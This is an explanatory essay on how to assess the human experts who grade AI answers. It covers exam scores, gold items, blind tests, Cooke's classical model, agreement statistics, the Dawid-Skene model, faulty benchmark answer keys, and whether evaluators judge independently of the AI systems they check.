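Participants had firm and consistent ideas about who would do well. Their scores for themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' scores for them (0.68 to 0.94), and more experienced people had higher status in every workshop. In two workshops, people formed these rankings after introductions of about a minute each. A colleague's recommendation may therefore add little to the CV.

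Status was only weakly related to accuracy. Before the groups discussed the questions, the correlations ranged from 0.39 in favour of high-status experts to 0.22 against them. None was statistically significant, either before discussion or when participants answered again afterwards. Burgman and colleagues conclude that accurate people can't be identified by their status, only by testing them.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The status comparisons involved between 13 and 25 people per workshop, too few to detect a moderate relationship reliably. High-status experts did better in four of the six workshops before discussion and in five after it. Combining the six correlations between status and accuracy, with more weight for the larger groups, gives a positive correlation of about 0.19 in both rounds. High-status experts are probably somewhat more accurate, but a correlation of that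 size would account for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler suggest that one reason people may learn so little from experience is that they get accurate feedback only when the task is predictable. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but a person who grades AI answers seldom finds out, and can repeat the same mistake for years while gaining seniority. Larrick and Feiler also warn against identifying experts by how well they reason, because an astrologer can argue consistently and eloquently about things that have no connection with what happens.

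### Why an examination may be better evidence

Even in medicine, holding a certificate does not consistently predict better performance. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* summarises several studies of heart patients. In one study of 101,251 heart attack patients, board-certified doctors followed recommended care more often than other doctors, but their patients were no more likely to survive. Another study of heart attacks found that certified doctors' patients were more likely to survive.

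Examination scores give a clearer picture. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States and 455,120 hospital stays by their patients. Each doctor had a certification examination score and a set of ratings from the end of training. The analysis adjusted for differences between hospitals and for patients' characteristics, so doctors should not look better simply because they worked at better hospitals or treated healthier people.

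Patients of doctors in the top quarter of examination scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction means roughly one fewer death for every 360 hospital stays. Patients of the top-scoring doctors were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days. High training ratings were not significantly associated with any of the outcomes.

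*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for the American licensing examination. Among 150,907 patients and 1,744 physicians in Pennsylvania, each standard deviation increase in a physician's score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital, although the upper end of the confidence interval was close to no effect. Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls the examination data, carried out the study, so they had an interest in finding that the scores matter.

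In the same analysis, board certification had an estimated effect of about 13% lower odds of death, larger than the effect of one standard deviation on the examination. The certification effect was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that certification has no value. The lack of significance could be because a certificate reduces a whole range of scores to pass or fail.

Wakeford and colleagues used British data to compare doctors' marks at their first attempt at postgraduate examinations with later sanctions by the General Medical Council. Doctors with marks near the very bottom of the range were about 12 times more likely to have been sanctioned than those near the very top. The risk fell steadily as marks rose, across the whole range. An employer who asks only whether someone passed therefore misses useful information.

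The clinical examinations, in which candidates deal with patients or actors playing them, predicted sanctions better than the written ones. Sanctions cover misconduct and criminal convictions as well as poor medical work, so the result only indirectly supports testing AI evaluators on a sample of the actual job.

An examination may predict better than seniority because it measures what a person can do. Candidates answer comparable questions, and their reputation doesn't affect their score on a multiple-choice paper. Seniority increases with years in practice, whether or not someone keeps learning. Alternatively, people who do well in examinations may be more able or more careful in general. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that success in examinations and good professional conduct may have common psychological causes. An employer could use the scores in either case, but scores that mostly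 reflect general ability are less useful for finding out whether someone knows a particular subject.

The relationship is also too weak to settle individual cases. Sanctioned doctors scored 0.68 standard deviations below the others on average. If marks in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a randomly chosen sanctioned doctor would have the lower mark in about 68% of comparisons with an unsanctioned one, compared with 50% by chance. The evidence also concerns treating patients, which a doctor can do well without being good at finding errors in someone else's answer.

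When choosing AI evaluators, a supervised examination is also better evidence of independent understanding than a degree earned through coursework because, if the supervision worked, the person passed without help from an AI system. But the result only shows what they understood on the day of the examination. It can't show whether they still rely on that understanding, since a licensed evaluator might have passed with high marks years before starting to paste answers into a chatbot.

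## How is a track record measured?

A track record, unlike an examination, shows how well a person does the work itself. The most direct way to measure one is to give the person tasks with known answers and count how many they get right.

### Gold items and pass marks

Suppose the hospital gives every applicant 20 gold items and accepts those who get at least 18 right. If an applicant judges each item correctly with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

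P(pass) = 190a¹⁸(1 − a)² + 20a¹⁹(1 − a) + a²⁰

If an applicant must get at least 18 of 20 items right to pass, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 18, 19 and 20 right. An applicant who is right 90% of the time has about a 68% chance of passing, and one who is right 70% of the time has about a 3.5% chance.

The quality of the accepted graders also depends on who applies. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 200 are strong and right 90% of the time, and 800 are weak and right 70% of the time. About 135 strong applicants and 28 weak ones will pass, so about 83% of the accepted graders will be strong. If only 50 of the 1,000 were strong, about 34 of each kind would pass, so about half of the accepted graders would be weak.

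A longer test better separates strong applicants from the rest, but only if the pass mark suits the test's length. The table uses the original mix of applicants, one fifth of whom are strong.

| Test | Strong applicants who pass | Weak applicants who pass | Share of passers who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 18 to pass | 68% | 3.5% | 83% |
| 40 items, 36 to pass | 63% | 0.3% | 98% |
| 40 items, 34 to pass | 90% | 2.4% | 90% |

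Doubling the test to 40 items and keeping the pass mark at 90% excludes nearly all the weak applicants. It still turns away more than a third of the strong ones, because their true accuracy is exactly the pass mark. Lowering the pass mark to 34 out of 40 gives better results than the 20-item test in every column.

A score based on only a few items is also imprecise. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 gold items right could plausibly have a true accuracy of about 70% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). If they score 90% on 200 gold items, the range narrows to 85–93%.

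The choice of items matters as much as the number. If 18 of the 20 gold items are correct answers, a grader who approves everything will score 18 and pass. With ten correct and ten incorrect answers, the same grader would score 10. An employer should record separately how often each grader approves correct answers and how often they reject incorrect ones. An overall score can also hide a gap in someone's knowledge. The dermatologist could get all 16 skin questions right but only two of the four kidney questions, and still score 18.

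The Mechanical Turk study by Zhang and colleagues offers only weak evidence that people who do well on an entrance test go on to do better work. Among workers who finished the longer task, the four who had made no mistakes on the entrance test agreed with one another more than the eight who had made one (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.443 against 0.358). But one of those eight was the worker who had probably stopped trying, which may account for much of the difference.

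### Declared and blind tests

People who know they are taking a test may work more carefully than usual. Forensic laboratories test their examiners in two ways. In a *declared* proficiency test, a fingerprint examiner knows that the prints are part of a test. In a *blind* test, the laboratory's quality staff invent a case and submit it through the same channels as real evidence, so the examiner treats it like any other.

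A declared test measures what examiners can do when they try hard, since they may spend extra time on it or ask a colleague to check the result. A blind test measures their ordinary work and can also expose other people's mistakes, such as a clerk mislabeling a sample before the examiner sees it.

Blind tests are harder to arrange because the invented case has to look real. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory in Texas, began running them in 2015 alongside its declared tests. By its own count, it submitted 973 blind samples up to 2018, and analysts recognised only 51 of them as tests.

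Blind testing is much easier to do with people who grade AI answers on a screen, because a gold item looks the same as any other task. If one answer in 20 is a gold item, a grader who marks 1,000 answers will mark 50 gold items without knowing which they are. An employer can compare the grader's score on those items with their score on the entrance test. A large drop suggests that the grader has become careless or had help with the test. Hidden gold items would probably have caught the Mechanical Turk worker who submitted scores faster than anyone could read the articles.

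The method stops working once graders can recognise the gold items. This can happen if an employer reuses the items too often, if graders exchange notes, or if the items are noticeably easier than the other work. Even when graders can't recognise the items, a correct answer doesn't show whether the grader knew it or got it from an AI system.

### Experts who estimate quantities

Some evaluators estimate quantities instead of marking answers right or wrong. For example, a developer might ask biologists how many weeks a model's advice would save a trained laboratory worker. An expert who answers "between two and ten weeks" also shows how uncertain they are, which is useful information that a count of right answers would leave out.

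The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model* for scoring such experts. A facilitator asks the questions of real interest together with some *seed questions*, to which only the facilitator knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answer should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

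The *calibration* score measures how closely the expert's results match those shares:

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the share of true values expected in bin i, and sᵢ is the share that fell there. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

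An expert could be well calibrated and still useless, by giving enormous ranges. The model therefore also scores how informative the ranges are. For each question,

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢR / dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the width of bin i and R is the width of the whole range under consideration. The narrower an expert's central bins, the higher the score. The expert's final information score is the average over the questions. The model then sets

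weight = calibration × information

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. As *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains, experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight at all.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. For the first, the true values fall into the four bins 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, so the calibration score is 1. The second gives ranges that are far too narrow, and the true values fall into each bin five times, so the calibration score is about 0.00014. Even with three times the first expert's information score, the second would receive less than a two-thousandth of the first's weight.

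*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) is an example from outside AI. The facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, and only the analysts had the answers. Experts gave a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate for each type of food. The combined forecast gave the most weight to the experts who had been most accurate and informative about past prices.

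Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which Cooke and his colleague Goossens compared teachers with students. On technical questions, the teachers did significantly better on both calibration and information.

Cooke and Goossens also compared the classical model, across 45 studies, with a simple average of everyone's estimates and with the best-scoring expert's estimates alone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* criticizes this comparison for two reasons. The comparison judged the methods by calibration times information, the same product that sets the classical model's weights. It also scored each method on the seed questions that had been used to set those weights, which is like letting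 students take an exam after seeing the answers.

*Cross-validation* deals with the second criticism by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies. The classical model beat a simple average in 32 studies when they used the same questions to set and test the weights, and in 26 when they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the others. If the methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be less than 0.1%.

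The first criticism still applies, however, because the weighted estimates were less well calibrated than the simple average on the held-out questions. They performed better overall because they were about twice as informative. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might therefore prefer the simple average.

Another weakness is the small number of seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* reports that Bolger and Rowe think ten seed questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Twenty questions can be enough to identify an extremely overconfident expert, as in the example above, but they are too few to reliably rank two fairly good ones.

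The formula also treats the seed questions as independent, but they often aren't. An expert who misjudges the price of wheat will probably be wrong about bread, flour and pasta too, so those three questions provide less evidence than three independent ones would. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

### Agreement without an answer key

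Gold items and seed questions both require known answers. At the frontier of a subject there may be none, so an employer has only the evaluators' own verdicts to judge them by.

The usual first step is to calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two graders for chance. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers, each approves half of them, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

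Another pair of graders also agrees on 90 of 100 answers, but they both approve 85 and both reject only 5. Each grader also rejects 5 answers that the other approves. Both therefore approve 90% overall, which makes chance agreement 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa only 0.44. The lower kappa reflects that these graders can't reliably agree on which answers are bad. Of the 15 answers that at least one grader rejects, both reject only 5.

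Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement among larger groups of raters. Inel, Draws and Aroyo note in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) that researchers usually treat an alpha above 0.8 as strong agreement and one near 0.6 as acceptable. A value near or below 0.33 could mean that the task is subjective, the instructions are poor or the raters are unqualified. Inel et al. propose repeating the work at different times, with similar or different raters, which could help an employer tell these explanations apart. If a better-qualified group working from the same instructions agrees much more, the original raters were probably the problem.

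Agreement between evaluators is evidence of accuracy only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they all learned from the same outdated textbook, they will all approve the same wrong drug dose, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, will be high.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Kappa gives one figure for a pair or group. It can't show which member of the group is the weak one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each evaluator's accuracy and the correct answers at the same time. It works in rounds:

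1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each evaluator's error rates by comparing their verdicts with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to evaluators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

The full model estimates separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers, because some graders are too lenient and others too strict. This simpler example assumes that each grader is equally accurate on both kinds and that half the answers are correct. The pharmacologist, the kidney specialist and the dermatologist mark 100 answers. The pharmacologist is outvoted on 10, the kidney specialist on 15 and the dermatologist on 40, so their provisional accuracies are 90%, 85% and 60%.

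Now take an answer that only the pharmacologist approved. The odds that it is correct are

(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.15 / 0.85) × (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 1.06

which is a probability of about 51%. The majority rejected the answer, but the model now considers it slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In the next round the dermatologist's estimated accuracy falls to 51%, little better than guessing, while the pharmacologist's is still 89%. The probability that the answer is correct rises to 62%.

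The model has identified the weakest grader without an answer key. It assumes that, once we know whether an answer is correct, one grader's mistake doesn't make another grader more or less likely to make the same mistake. Most graders must also do better than chance, or the model may label correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct.

Suppose two people who copy verdicts from the same AI system replace the kidney specialist and the dermatologist. The AI system is right 80% of the time. The pharmacologist is right 90% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. The two copyists always outvote him, so the model first estimates their accuracy at 100%. The pharmacologist agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the answers, so the model estimates his accuracy at 74%. Further rounds don't change these estimates, so the most accurate of the three graders ranks last.

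Adding more evaluators helps only if they judge independently. Ten people who use the same AI system would make the model's estimates even more overconfident.

### Consistency and predictions about others

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a test that does not depend on what other evaluators think. Their *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio*, which builds on an idea of the statistician William Cochran, starts from the assumption that an expert can tell different cases apart and will judge the same case in the same way each time:

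CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

The calculation requires an evaluator to score every item more than once without knowing that some are repeats. Discrimination is the variance of the evaluator's average scores for the items, multiplied by the number of times each item was scored. Inconsistency is the variance among scores for the same item, averaged across items.

Suppose a grader scores three answers twice each on a ten-point scale, giving 9 and 8 to the first, 5 and 5 to the second, and 1 and 2 to the third. The grader's discrimination is 24.5 and inconsistency is 0.33, so the ratio is about 74. Another grader gives the same answers 6 and 4, 5 and 7, and 4 and 6. This grader's scores differ more between two readings of the same answer than between different answers, so the ratio is 0.33.

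A low ratio is a good reason to doubt an evaluator, but a high ratio is much weaker evidence in their favour because someone can apply a bad rule consistently. A grader who scores answers by length will separate them clearly and repeat the same scores every time. The dermatologist could also get an excellent ratio by checking how close each dose is to the standard adult dose, and any other evaluator who used that rule would look like an expert too.

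"Surprisingly popular" voting, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, is designed to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each evaluator gives a verdict and predicts what share of the group will choose each verdict. The method selects the verdict that gets more votes than the group predicted.

Suppose ten graders judge the standard dose for the patient with weak kidneys. Seven approve it and expect 90% of the group to do the same. Three reject it but expect 70% of the group to approve, because they know that approving it is a common mistake. On average, the group predicts 84% approval and 16% rejection. The actual rejection rate is 30%, higher than predicted, so rejection is "surprisingly popular" and the method selects it. An employer could build a track record by counting how often each grader votes for the selected verdict.

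The method assumes that people who know the right answer are also better at predicting the mistake others will make. It fails if the three dissenters are cranks who know that few people share their theory, since they would give the same votes and predictions as three specialists. It also fails if nobody knows the right answer, because when all ten approve the dose and expect everyone else to, there is no surprising verdict to find.

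### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key from outside the group can expose a mistake that all its members share. But people write answer keys too, and they can be wrong even after experts have reviewed them. Audits found errors in four well-known benchmarks:

- Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes an audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the organisers' own audits.
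- FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Its developer, the research organisation Epoch AI, reports corrections in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. OpenAI explains what its auditors found in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).
- SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, which OpenAI audited later and discusses in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

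| Benchmark | Who ran the audit | What they examined | Share with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | FutureHouse | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own AI agent and independent specialists | About 30% contradicted by published research |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The organisers, Phan and colleagues | A sample of 300 questions, after fixing problems found in an earlier sample of 300 | 15.4% disputed by experts |
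| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | All 350 problems, with AI-assisted review followed by human review | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers per task | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 731 public tasks, of which software flagged 286 for review by AI agents and by five engineers per task | 27.4% of all 731 according to the agent review, 34.1% according to the engineers |

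The percentages measure different things. FutureHouse counted answers that conflicted with published research, and about another 20% depended on interpretation. But published papers can be wrong, and some of the exam's questions draw on their writers' own experiments, which an outsider may not be able to check in the literature.

The organisers let question writers respond to objections before deciding whether a dispute remained. This method gave a disagreement rate of about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Counting every question to which a single reviewer objected would have raised the rate to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure. In several cases one reviewer knew of a crucial fact or a decades-old paper that the others had missed, so a majority of experts could be wrong too.

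The exam's design helps explain the errors. Its reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to check a worked solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also accepted only questions that leading AI models failed. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the question is accepted.

A filter like this can turn a small share of questions with wrong answer keys into a large one. The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and the models never matched them, all 2,100 of those questions would get through and make up about 16% of the 13,000.

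Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba measured how much the errors affected models' scores. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the team's corrected version of the exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers, because the team also recorded faults in the worked solutions.

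The FrontierMath benchmark shows that expert review can miss errors even when professional mathematicians write the problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days, so thorough checks are expensive. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 135 problems repaired and 12 removed. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so it had an interest in the results, but Epoch AI ran the review and published the changes itself.

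Programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified use automatic tests as the answer key. Three experts independently reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task before the benchmark was released. A later audit of 138 tasks found that 35.5% had tests that were too strict. One test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

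OpenAI audited only tasks that its own model struggled with, and errors are likely to be more common among those. It found about 82 faulty tasks. If the 362 unaudited tasks had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%, so the 59.4% figure should not be applied to all 500. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one AI system answered confidently but was marked wrong on. This method finds errors efficiently, but measuring how common they are would require an audit of randomly chosen questions.

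In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks and engineers reviewed only those, so any faults in the other 445 went uncounted. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Some tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass, so a wrong answer key can make a score too high as well as too low.

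An employer that takes gold items from a faulty benchmark may reject its best applicants and pass others who make the same mistakes as the answer key. Suppose 15% of the answers in the key are wrong and an applicant judges every item correctly. On a 20-item test with a pass mark of 18, that applicant would pass only about 40% of the time. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the chance would fall to 3.5%, the same as for someone who is right 70% of the time on a test with a correct key.

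Employers can reduce this risk by using only gold items that several qualified people have solved independently. They can also let applicants challenge a mark by explaining why they think the key is wrong, much as Humanity's Last Exam invited the public to report errors after its release. Someone qualified then has to judge the explanation, which takes more time than comparing an answer with a key. But proving that the key is wrong is better evidence of an applicant's ability than giving another matching answer.

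## What does it mean to understand a domain independently?

When an applicant claims that an answer key is wrong, someone has to judge the applicant's reasons, and knowing the official answer doesn't help. The person judging has to understand the subject and think independently, and it is possible to do only one of these. The dermatologist in the hospital example thinks for himself but doesn't understand kidneys, so he gets them wrong. A pharmacologist who has taken to pasting answers into a chatbot understands the subject but has stopped judging independently.

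### Knowing that and understanding why

Suppose the pharmacologist tells a hospital clerk that the usual dose is too high for the patient with weak kidneys. The clerk has good reason to trust him, so she now knows this and would mark that answer correctly. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, the philosopher Alison Hills (2015) calls a statement *pure testimony* if it comes with no indication of why it is true. In her example, someone says that an extra 1% on sales tax would raise a certain sum. A listener who has checked that the speaker knows about tax should believe the figure, and gains knowledge by doing so.

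The clerk's knowledge covers one drug and one patient. If the next question is about a drug that the liver removes almost entirely, the usual dose may be fine, but she can't work that out. She could be told that the kidneys clear half of the first drug, repeat it, and still not know how much to reduce the dose. To understand why the dose is too high, she would have to see how the speed at which the drug leaves the body depends on both the share the kidneys clear and how well this patient's kidneys work.

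Evaluators need to understand a domain independently because most of the answers they judge are new to them. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts. It defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Someone who had only memorised a thousand correct verdicts would have many true beliefs but lack the skill to judge a new answer.

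In 2009 Hills listed six abilities a person needs to understand why something is so. She was writing about moral questions, such as why plagiarism is wrong, but none of the abilities is specific to morality. The table applies the list to the model's answer about the drug dose.

| Ability | Applied to the drug dose |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the pharmacologist's calculation that the patient clears the drug at 0.625 of the usual rate |
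| Explain it in one's own words | Say why the drug builds up, without repeating his phrases |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Conclude from the kidneys' share and condition that the usual dose is too high |
| Draw the conclusion in a similar case | For a drug that the kidneys remove 80% of, and a patient whose kidneys work at half the normal rate, conclude that the daily dose should fall by about 40% |
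| Give the reason for the conclusion | Name slow clearance by the kidneys, on hearing that the dose is too high |
| Give the reason in a similar case | Suggest that the liver removes nearly all of another drug, on hearing that its usual dose suits the same patient |

The two abilities that involve similar cases are the hardest to imitate from memory. The clerk could memorize the pharmacologist's explanation and paraphrase it fairly well, but she has never heard the answer for the second drug.

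Hills also holds that nobody can understand why something is true if it is false. The dermatologist may explain fluently that the dose is safe because it is the standard one for adults, but the dose is not safe, so he doesn't understand the case.

An evaluator also needs an ability that the list leaves out, which is to notice what matters without being told. Four of the six abilities start from a correct reason or conclusion that someone has supplied, and the other two concern explaining a conclusion the person already accepts. An evaluator reading an AI system's answer has no such reason or conclusion to start from. If a colleague reminded the dermatologist that the kidneys clear half the drug, he could probably do the rest of the calculation, but nobody reminds him and he doesn't think of it himself. A test for evaluators therefore has to check whether they notice what matters, as well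 as whether they can reason from it once someone points it out.

### A follower who adds nothing

Goldman's paper also contains a precise way to define independence, based on when a second expert's agreement gives an outsider more reason to believe the first. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, each follower is exactly as reliable as he is. But someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the truth by hearing that ten thousand followers share it.

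Goldman calls such a follower a *non-discriminating reflector*, someone who is just as likely to agree with a source when the source is wrong as when it is right. Someone who agrees with only 80% of the source's claims is still a non-discriminating reflector if they accept 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones.

When the source is an AI system and the second person is an evaluator, the value of an approval follows from Bayes' rule:

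odds that the answer is right, after approval = odds before × P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong)

Suppose the AI system's answers are right with probability 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. A competent evaluator approves 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Her approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which raises them to about 43 to 1, or a probability of about 0.98. A reflector approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.90.

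| Evaluator | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Probability that an approved answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent evaluator | 95% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Reflector who approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Reflector who approves 80% of answers | 80% | 80% | 0.90 |
| Copyist whose second AI system makes most of the same mistakes | 95% | 80% | 0.91 |

The competent evaluator's rejections are informative too. When she rejects an answer, the probability that it is right falls from 0.90 to 0.36. More than a third of her rejections are still mistaken, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. The hospital should therefore have someone recheck the rejected answers before it counts them as errors.

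Overall accuracy would hide most of this difference, as it does when most gold items are correct answers. The reflector who approves everything judges 90% of answers correctly, and the competent evaluator judges 93.5% correctly.

Whether someone is a reflector depends on the claim. The dermatologist may be excellent at telling right answers about rashes from wrong ones, but he approves the standard dose for patients with weak kidneys whether or not it is safe. His approval of the dose is no better as evidence than a reflector's, although he is following nobody. The two approval rates show whether a verdict adds evidence, but not why. An employer needs to know why in order to predict how well each person will judge other answers, because the dermatologist will do better when the subject returns to rashes, while the copyist may do better or worse with a different chatbot.

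Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add something. The second person may reach the conclusion without relying on the first, like two eyewitnesses who each see the same event. The pharmacologist does this if he works out the dose before he reads the model's answer. Or the second person may listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. The pharmacologist does this if he reads the model's explanation and then considers whether the patient takes another drug that slows the liver. He could have rejected the answer in either case.

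The second way is riskier because an explanation draws the reader's attention to the points it mentions and away from those it omits. Where time allows, evaluators will make better use of their own knowledge if they work out an answer before looking at the model's.

### When two judges find the same questions hard

Many evaluators fall between the reflector and the fully independent judge, with mistakes that partly overlap with the AI system's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI systems that write software and test it for security flaws, offers a way to measure this overlap. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair, so the same tester can be independent of one builder but not of another. A person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of that machine.

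Let b be the chance that an AI system gets a particular question wrong, and t the chance that an evaluator misses the error if there is one. Both vary from question to question. If the two don't influence each other on any given question, the share of all answers that are wrong and still get through is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the questions that are hard for the AI system are also hard for the evaluator. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard:

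| | AI system is wrong | Evaluator misses an error | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Hard questions | 18% | 35% | 6.3% |
| All questions | 10% | 20% | 3.2% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 2%, so the true figure is 1.6 times what an employer would expect from looking at each separately. Ghanem calls this the *coincident-failure ratio*, which is 1 if the failures are independent and higher if they tend to occur together.

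The employer can estimate the ratio by comparing an evaluator's miss rate on the AI system's own errors with her miss rate on errors that somebody planted independently. In this example, she misses 20% of errors spread evenly over the questions but 32% of the system's own, because most of the system's errors are in the hard half. If she approves 95% of right answers, her approval raises the probability that an answer is right to 0.96, not the 0.98 implied by a 20% miss rate. An employer who measures evaluators only on planted errors could therefore overestimate how reliable their approval is.

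People's mistakes overlap as well. Ghanem recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs did not fail independently. There is a further reason to expect overlap among AI systems, since models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public text. A copyist therefore can't make his verdicts independent merely by using another company's chatbot. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, copied verdicts will be worth less as the systems improve, even though each system is right more often.

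### Does anyone judge independently?

The pharmacologist learned from reading, not from his own research, that the kidneys remove half the drug. He also trusts the laboratory that measured the patient's kidney function and the company that built its equipment. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, and so does a scientist who relies on an expert in another field. If all expertise depends on other people in this way, it seems unfair to criticize the copyist for relying on a machine.

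Goldman accepts that people often lack an expert's reasons but denies that their trust must be blind. Someone who doesn't have the expert's reasons for a claim may still have good reasons to think the expert has them. The pharmacologist can't repeat the study that measured the drug's clearance, but he may know that other laboratories got the same result. Goldman's account of expertise also includes the skill of finding relevant material in outside "data-banks", so an expert doesn't have to memorize everything.

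This reply also helps the copyist, up to a point. If he knows that his second AI system scored 94% on prescription questions, he has good reason to believe its answers, and most of his beliefs about drug doses may well be true. But his agreement gives the hospital no evidence beyond the second system's verdict, which the hospital could get without paying him.

A more radical objection comes from *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 article by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as automatically as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for others. On their view, he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks.

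The copyist could argue in the same way that the chatbot on his phone is part of his mind. He always has it with him, consults it without effort, and trusts its answers. A chatbot can also do things that Otto's notebook can't, such as apply a principle to a new drug, so the copyist and his phone together might show all six of Hills's abilities.

If this is correct, the enlarged mind still has the same weakness, because the calculation doesn't depend on where one draws the boundary of the person. If the second AI system approves 80% of the first one's wrong answers, so does the mind that includes it, and that mind's approval raises the probability that an answer is correct only from 0.90 to 0.91.

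An evaluator needs to be independent of the system under evaluation and of any system that shares its errors, but not of all other people and tools. Using a calculator doesn't compromise this independence, and using a drug handbook usually doesn't either. But if the handbook gives the wrong figure for a drug's clearance and the model learned that figure from it, a pharmacologist who looks up the drug there will approve the model's mistake in good faith.

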